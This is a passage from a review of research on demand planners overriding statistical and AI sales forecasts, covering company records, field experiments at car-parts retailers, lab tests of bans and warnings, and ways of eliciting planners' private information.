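Fildes and Goodwin attribute the success of large changes to the nerve needed to make them. Senior managers notice if a planner doubles a forecast and the sales don't come, so planners usually want solid information before making a large change. A planner with only a rumour will hedge by making a small one. Some small changes may reflect no information, only a wish to show that someone has worked on the forecast.

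The working paper therefore uses the size of a change as a stand-in for how reliable the planner's information was. A change counts as large if it was bigger than the median for that company and direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of large increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of small ones, which is not much better than chance. The figures for reductions were 79% and 63%.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, point out that a change in the right direction still makes a forecast worse if it is more than twice the change needed. If the software predicts 600 and sales turn out to be 700, any forecast between 600 and 800 is an improvement. Of the manufacturers' increases, roughly a third were in the wrong direction, a third were too small and a third were too large.

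Nobody recorded what the planners knew, so the link between size and knowledge is an inference. The working paper also gives evidence against relying too much on that link, since the bias in the final forecasts tended to grow with the size of the change. The drug company's records, which Fildes and Goodwin analysed in more detail in 2021, show the same problem. The table gives forecast value added for changes of different sizes.

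| Direction | Under 10% | 10% to 50% | 50% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | −10.6% | −2.8% | −9.9% |
| Lowered | 3.4% | 25.1% | 69.5% |

Large reductions improved accuracy a lot, although the last figure rests on only 79 forecasts. Increases of every size reduced accuracy. At this company, large reductions, unlike large increases, were therefore a good sign that the planner had useful information.

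Part of the apparent advantage of reductions could come from shortages. If a planner lowers a forecast from 600 to 500 and the company stocks only 500, it can't sell more than that, and the reduction looks right even if customers wanted 580. The drug company used its order records to remove the effect of shortages from its sales history, which should limit the problem there. A company that scores overrides against raw sales would be more likely to overrate reductions.

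### Why planners step in

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products, but results varied a lot between datasets. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, quote a range of 16.5% to 84.4%, apparently for the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate.

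Improving just over half of the forecasts is better than making random changes, which would add noise and make most products' forecasts worse. But planners are supposed to use relevant information that the software lacks, and the pooled data contained only weak evidence that they did so effectively. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues.

A large error in the previous forecast may prompt a planner to override the next one, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*. Suppose the software predicts sales of 600 and the company happens to sell 700. A planner who takes this as a trend may raise the next forecast to 680, but sales then return to 600. Petropoulos and colleagues list motives besides knowledge of special events, including wanting to match senior managers' targets and wanting to feel some ownership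 of a forecast from software that planners don't trust.

#### Overconfidence

The 2007 account describes people at forecast meetings finding a cause for almost every movement in a sales graph. They said, for example, that customers had stocked up two months earlier because they expected a price rise, and that customers hadn't done so before the previous year's rise because interest rates were high. A planner who can explain every past movement will probably expect to predict the next one, even when the movements are mostly random. Fildes and Goodwin add that making adjustments can create an illusion of control, which encourages more adjustments.

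Feedback could correct this, but the companies made little use of it. In a survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for overrides, yet none of the four that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. The drug company held 17 forecast meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. The managers believed their changes were valuable but had never checked. They changed 62% of the forecasts considered at these meetings, and 51% of the changes improved accuracy.

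Tiredness may also affect which forecasts people change. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers tend to adjust more of the forecasts discussed early in a meeting and accept the later ones unchanged. If so, the order of the agenda is unintentionally part of the company's routing rule.

#### Optimism or caution?

Optimism is the usual explanation for the excess of mistaken increases, especially when sales and marketing staff are enthusiastic about a promotion. The working paper tested another explanation, that planners were right about the effect but wrong about the month. If so, they should rarely have adjusted in the wrong direction the following month, but a third of the manufacturers' next adjustments were also in the wrong direction.

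Incentives can produce the same bias. In a survey that Fahimnia and colleagues cite, 64% of forecasters thought that predicting too little was costlier than predicting too much. An operations department may therefore raise a forecast on purpose to avoid running out. Sales staff may prefer a low forecast if the company rewards them for beating it. The records contain only the final number, so we can't tell from them whether a forecaster was too optimistic or raised the number on purpose.

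If planners are padding their forecasts, a company can ask them for expected sales and decide separately how much extra stock to hold. If their changes have a steady bias, it can correct the figures automatically. For example, if a planner's increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been, the company could apply half of each new one, so a forecast raised from 600 to 700 would become 650. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts, so planners' changes can contain useful information even when their size is wrong.

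### Promotions, launches and the pandemic

Records split by type of event would better test whether planners help in unusual situations. The most direct evidence is on promotions. *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues, 2012) used weekly data from one manufacturer. According to Fahimnia and colleagues' summary, planners' changes during promotions could improve accuracy but were often too large.

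Trapero and colleagues also asked whether a statistical model that included promotions could replace the planners' changes. Their results with a combined model suggest that planners still added some value. A promotion is an exception only for software that forecasts from past sales alone. Once the software has the promotions calendar, the planner needs to know something else to improve the forecast, such as how a particular supermarket will display the product.

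Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study by Van den Broeke and others, who found that planners' changes to forecasts got larger and more positive as the date of sale approached but did not consistently improve accuracy. Planners should know most about a promotion or a shortage just before it happens, so this finding counts against the idea that their changes mainly reflect what they know.

The evidence on product launches comes from a single client of the software vendor e2open. In a blog post for the vendor, Stidsen reports that overrides of e2open's AI forecasts did the most harm on new products and those whose sales were still ramping up. Overrides raised the error by about three percentage points on established products and lowered it by about six on products the client was phasing out. These figures need caution, because a vendor has reason to publish cases in which its forecasts beat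 the client's staff. The pattern still makes sense, since planners know when their company is going to withdraw a product, which the sales history doesn't show. With a new product, neither the planner nor the software has much information, and the planner may also be hoping that it succeeds.

This is a problem for novelty routing, because a launch and a withdrawal could both get high novelty scores. Sending both to a planner would improve one forecast and worsen the other.

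Records that compare overrides before and during the pandemic are hard to find. That period should have been the best test of overrides, because years of sales history became a poor guide almost overnight. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues argue in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that human judgment can be extremely valuable when a disruption makes a model's assumptions obsolete, but they warn that people may adjust too little from old figures. It is still unclear which effect was larger in demand planning in 2020.

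### Overriding machine-learning forecasts

The software in the four-company study mostly used simple extrapolation. Newer systems can account for prices, weather and holidays, so planners have fewer exceptions to catch.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts from a large European grocery retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day in 2019. Planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. Large increases were common but often wrong, while large reductions were rarer and generally more accurate. The same pattern had appeared with older forecasting software.

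*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, from KLU, the university where Khosrowabadi and Hoberg worked, adds that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, or some 1.5 million, and that half of the changes helped. Some of the others failed because planners counted the same factor twice, raising a forecast for hot weather or a discount that the AI had already included. When planners had information the AI lacked, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans, more than 70% of their changes were likely to help.

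The 5% is far below the manufacturers' 70% but closer to the share at the British retailer, where planners changed about 10% of their forecasts two decades ago. The number of forecasts each planner handles may affect this share more than the quality of the software does. Planners at the grocery retailer paid more attention to expensive products, so they chose which forecasts to review partly by stakes.

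Planners seem to respond to how well the software performs. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) combined laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional model to an AI system. Planners made smaller changes as the forecasts improved. They also reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI. Soon after a company installs a new system, a few visible mistakes might therefore lead planners to override many good forecasts.

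### The forecasts that planners left alone

The manufacturers' planners overlooked some of the worst errors. The forecasts they left alone had the lowest median error but the highest mean, at 60.5%, so a few must have been very inaccurate. Repeating last month's sales would have given a mean error of 37.5% on nearly the same set. The software was usually better than that method, with a median error of 13.6% compared with 22.2%, but in some cases the latest sales already showed that its forecast was far off.

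An automatic check could have flagged those cases by looking for forecasts far from last month's sales. The gap is a crude novelty score, since a large one indicates that recent sales no longer fit the pattern the software expects. The check would also raise false alarms, for instance whenever a seasonal product was about to go on sale.

The records don't show whether planners would have corrected the flagged forecasts. For each forecast they left alone, a company knows the software's error but not what the planner would have predicted, so it can't calculate the reviewer advantage. If planners chose to override forecasts for products they knew something about, their results overstate how well they would do on cases that a novelty rule sent them. Their results may understate this if they often chose products out of habit or under pressure from colleagues. The records also don't show whether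 a planner examined and approved an unchanged forecast or nobody looked at it.

The most novel products are also mostly missing from the data. The working paper left out products without a continuous history of forecasts, and forecasts of zero, which often meant the company was withdrawing the product. The 2021 analysis of the drug company used only products with at least two years of sales. A newly launched medicine, for which the software has almost no history to extrapolate, would not have appeared in either.

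## Experiments with forecast overrides

Company records show how accurate a forecast was before and after a planner changed it, but not how the change affected profits. A shop that stocks 900 units on a planner's advice never learns what it would have earned by stocking 600. Comparing products whose forecasts planners changed with those they left alone doesn't help much, because planners choose which forecasts to change, and the two groups may differ in other ways. A retailer can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which stores or products will follow people's overrides. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in profit is the effect of the overrides.

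Overrides lowered profits by 5.77% in one large field experiment on car parts and raised them by 4.92% in another.

### A veto over the tool's decision

*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes the first experiment, at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer built an AI tool to flag underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The tool forecast demand for each product at each store from local car registrations, weather and the product's sales history. The company's buyers could veto a removal, and they vetoed more than half.

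Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha had a random selection of stores ignore the buyers' vetoes while other stores followed them, which let the researchers compare the results of following and ignoring the same vetoes. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

Stores that followed the vetoes were 5.77% less profitable. The vetoes raised profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are fairly new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range. If growth products had earned 5% of profits, for example, the vetoes would have had to cut profits on the rest by about 7.3% to produce the overall loss.

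The result for growth products is the closest these experiments come to testing novelty routing, and it favours people over the tool. A new part has little or no sales history for the tool to use. But while cars are under warranty, their owners go to dealerships, which order parts from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers see demand for a part before the retailer does. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers constantly discuss this demand.

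So the part was new to the tool, but the buyers could ask people who already knew it. This may explain why e2open's client had the opposite experience, with overrides doing the most harm on new products. A planner whose own company is launching a product may have no one to ask, because nobody has sold it yet. Novelty gives the reviewer an advantage only if someone has relevant experience and the reviewer can draw on it.

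### Changing the forecast but not the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports the second experiment, in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used. The algorithm still made the decision. For products in the comparison group, the algorithm used its own forecast with no human input. The two groups had similar margins, earlier stock levels, supplier sizes and shares of growth products.

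The experiment covered 17,476 products, 24 merchants and about 454,000 cases of adding a product to a store or removing it from one. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, by 13% to 17% on average.

The table shows the mean squared error of the forecasts, adjusted for the number of stores under review. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones.

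| Products | Algorithm alone | Merchants could change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| From large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| From small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 |

Only the improvements for growth products and high-margin products are statistically significant. For growth products, the merchants cut the error by about three-fifths, which agrees with the first experiment. This estimate is rough because there were only 521 growth products, and their shares in the two groups imply that the algorithm handled around 75 of them alone.

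Growth products also had the largest profit gain per decision, roughly eight times that of established products when calculated from the published coefficients. But they accounted for only about 2% of the decisions, so they supplied perhaps a seventh of the total gain. A retailer that let merchants change only the forecasts for growth products would therefore miss most of the available profit gain.

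Margin mattered more to the total. The fifth of products with the highest gross margin in the previous year produced 97% of the net gain. In two of the lower-margin tenths of products, overrides clearly reduced profits. The retailer already knows last year's margins, so it could use them as a stakes rule and have merchants review only the top two or three tenths. But this cut-off comes from the same data, so it would need a test on another year's decisions.

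A stakes rule works here partly because the merchants did better when more money was involved. Their changes made high-margin forecasts more accurate, but didn't significantly improve low-margin forecasts and might have made them worse. The researchers treat margin as a measure of the merchants' motivation.

Overrides added more profit for large suppliers' products than for small suppliers', although forecast errors barely changed for either. A company that judged its merchants only by forecast accuracy would have missed this difference in profit.

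#### Information or a steady correction?

The merchants could have improved the forecasts just by correcting a steady bias, which software can do by itself. To check for this, the researchers separated that correction from the merchants' effect on the remaining errors. Let ε be the algorithm's error (forecast minus actual demand) and η the merchant's change. The variance of the final error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

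The second term is the noise that the change adds. The third is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Changes reduce the variance only when the covariance is below −½ × var(η), so even a merchant with real information can fail to reduce it if the changes add too much noise.

These merchants passed the test because their changes removed 4,130 from the variance and added 2,361, for a net reduction of about 1,768. The average change was only 0.32 units, so hardly any of the improvement came from correcting a steady bias. The merchants had some idea of which forecasts were wrong, and in which direction.

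### Why one average is negative and the other positive

The difference comes from established products, where overrides lost money in the first experiment but made money on high-margin products in the second. Growth products were scarce in both experiments, so their number can't explain the difference.

One likely reason is the kind of override. Suppose a store has to sell four of a part each year to justify the shelf space. The tool predicts one sale, and a buyer has good reason to expect two. If the buyer can only veto the tool's decision to remove the part, acting on that forecast means keeping the part, which is the wrong decision even though the buyer's forecast is better. If the buyer can change the forecast to two instead, the tool still removes the part. Changing the forecast lets the buyer add what they know and leaves the rest of the calculation to the tool.

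A veto also works in only one direction, which is to keep a product that the tool would remove. Buyers who do this usually expect higher demand, and planners in the company records did much worse when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them. The products also differed, because the first tool sent buyers only underperformers, while nearly all the profit in the second experiment came from the products that had earned the most.

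Neither experiment tested both kinds of override on the same products, so the results don't show how much each of these differences contributed. The software may also have differed in quality. After the first experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested that buyers could choose which products the company stocks and let the algorithm distribute them across stores. This would use the buyers' knowledge of new parts without giving them a veto in every store.

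### Forecasts that are hard for everyone

In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) sorted forecasts by how uncertain they were, which the car-parts experiments did not do. They used machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer-goods company supplies to one of China's largest online retailers. They compared full automation with two arrangements in which people took part, either at the main steps of the forecast or at every step.

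People helped most with long-term forecasts when uncertainty was low. They helped least, and could do harm, with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high. This counts against a confidence rule, which would send planners the uncertain forecasts first. If a product's weekly sales vary randomly, a planner may have nothing to add and may see patterns in the noise.

The evidence is weaker than that from the car-parts experiments. Although the paper describes the study as a field experiment, the study compared products with similar turnover, price, segment and category. Products that got more human attention may still have differed in ways nobody recorded.

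### Bans and warnings

In the company records, small changes to forecasts often did harm, so a company might try to forbid them. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested such a ban on 130 business students in Sydney.

Each student forecast a product's sales for 41 simulated months, starting from a statistical forecast that ignored promotions. In nine of the months, a message board announced a promotion and gave the estimated effects of similar past ones. In seven others, it carried rumours, such as a sales manager's gut feeling. One group could change forecasts freely. For a second group, the system refused changes below a limit of 31 or 51 units, depending on how noisy the sales were. The system warned a third group if they tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, or if they left it unchanged in a month with one.

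The table gives the average percentage error, measured against the demand figures before the researchers added random noise.

| Months | Software alone | Free to change | Small changes banned | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 normal | 19.6 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 22.8 |
| 7 with rumours | 22.4 | 26.3 | 33.5 | 25.4 |
| 9 with promotions | 30.2 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 23.5 |
| All 41 | 22.4 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 23.4 |

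The ban on small changes made things worse. When the system refused a small change in a month with rumours, students responded two-thirds of the time by making a bigger one, and 79% of those bigger changes reduced accuracy. People usually make large changes because they have solid information, but the ban led students to make them when they had only a rumour. It also discouraged changes in promotion months, when they were needed.

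Students mostly ignored the warnings. In months without a promotion, they went ahead anyway more than three-quarters of the time. When advised to allow for a promotion, they did so 48% of the time. They also rated the warnings less acceptable to company forecasters than the ban.

The experiment didn't test a rule that accepts changes to the forecast only in promotion months. If students under that rule had done as well in those months as the unrestricted group, the overall error would have been 20.8%, lower than in any column of the table. The rule would send people the cases where the model is known to lack information, and it could be applied with a calendar instead of a novelty score. The students were forecasting invented products, so the size of the benefit is a poor guide to what a real company would gain, but the contrast between promotion months and other months is large.

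Goodwin and colleagues also describe two earlier findings that a company could use. In an experiment by Goodwin, requiring people to give a reason for each change to a forecast cut unnecessary changes without discouraging useful ones. A study by Willemain found that human changes are likely to help for products where a naive forecast beats the statistical one, and a company can look for such products in its own records.

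### Asking only for what the model lacks

Even when forecasters know about a promotion, they have trouble estimating its effect. In the experiments in *Use and misuse of information* (2016), forecasters knew the average rise in sales from past promotions, but other details about the products distracted them and they predicted too small an effect. *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* (De Baets and Harvey, 2018) found that people forecast too low for promotions and too high for normal periods. Giving them a crude statistical forecast reduced the random scatter in their forecasts but left both biases in place. When the statistical forecast already took full account of promotions, the biases almost disappeared and the scatter fell by 20%.

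So if the company knows its promotions in advance, it is better to put them into the model. A person is still useful for facts the model can't get, and the company then has to decide what to ask that person for.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares two questions whose answers are inputs to an algorithm that makes the final prediction. The usual question is "How much will we sell?" The alternative is "How much should the algorithm change its forecast because of things you know and it doesn't?"

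One question is better than the other only because people make random errors. Someone who gives a whole forecast makes errors in reading the sales history as well as in judging the private information, and the algorithm can't separate the two kinds of error. If people were perfectly consistent, the algorithm could work out the private part of the answer from the whole, and the two questions would be equally good.

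A simplified calculation shows the size of the problem. Let v be the variance of the private effect and e the variance of the random error in the person's answer. If the errors are unrelated and the algorithm gives the answer the best possible weight, the remaining variance is v × e ÷ (v + e). Suppose the private effect has a standard deviation of 50 units of sales, and people's errors have standard deviations of 50 units in reading the history and 20 in judging the private effect. The standard deviation of the remaining error is then about 37 units if the company asks for a whole forecast and 19 if it asks only for the adjustment. The choice of question hardly matters if people misjudge the private effect by 100 units instead of 20, because the remaining errors are then 46 and 45 units.

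Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the advantage of the second question grows with errors in handling public data and shrinks with errors in handling private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported both predictions.

#### The same weight every time

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people who keep full control of the decision tend to mix their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they know anything extra. For example, if the algorithm predicts 600 and a planner who always goes halfway predicts 700, the final forecast is 650. That is too low if the planner's extra 100 comes from real information, and too high if it comes from misreading the sales history.

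In an online experiment with predictions for 20 products, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them, cut the error by 25%. In a third, people learned to override the algorithm only in response to their private information, and the error fell by 34%. People who know the inputs can see which facts the forecast already includes, so they are less likely to count hot weather twice, as some grocery planners did.

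Another difficulty is that people react more strongly to errors by "AI". McKinley and colleagues found that people treated AI and traditional forecasts differently even when both performed identically, apparently because they had expected more of the AI. Asking reviewers for one fact limits how much this disappointment can affect the forecast.

#### A flag instead of a number

*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) tested a method called Human-Guided Learning, which requires even less input from the planner. The planner only tells the system that a special event is coming, and the model estimates the effect, according to the University of Arkansas' *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*. In a related method, Integrative Judgment Learning, the planner also estimates how strong the effect will be before the algorithm takes over.

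Brau and colleagues combined a laboratory experiment with a field study that used more than 3 million events from a partner company. Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than four established methods, including ordinary overrides, averaging the human and software forecasts, and correcting planners' figures for their past biases. It was about as accurate as Integrative Judgment Learning, and more accurate under some conditions. Planners' estimates of an event's size therefore added little or no accuracy beyond knowing that the event would happen.

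This fits the company records, where planners were better at choosing which forecasts to change, and in which direction, than at deciding by how much. It also suggests that overrides have done poorly partly because planners are asked for a new number instead of the information behind it. If a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 900 units for a festival that adds only 120, the forecast gets worse, but simply reporting that there will be a festival could improve it.

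The model can estimate the effect of a flagged festival on sales only if it has data on earlier festivals or on events it can treat as similar. Planners can flag the first lockdown of a pandemic, but the model has no past lockdowns to learn from, so a person also has to estimate the size of the effect, even if only roughly. For the next few events of the same kind, planners can supply just the flag and leave the estimate to the model. A new car part is an intermediate case, because a buyer can pass on how much a supplier has already sold, a number the algorithm could use directly.
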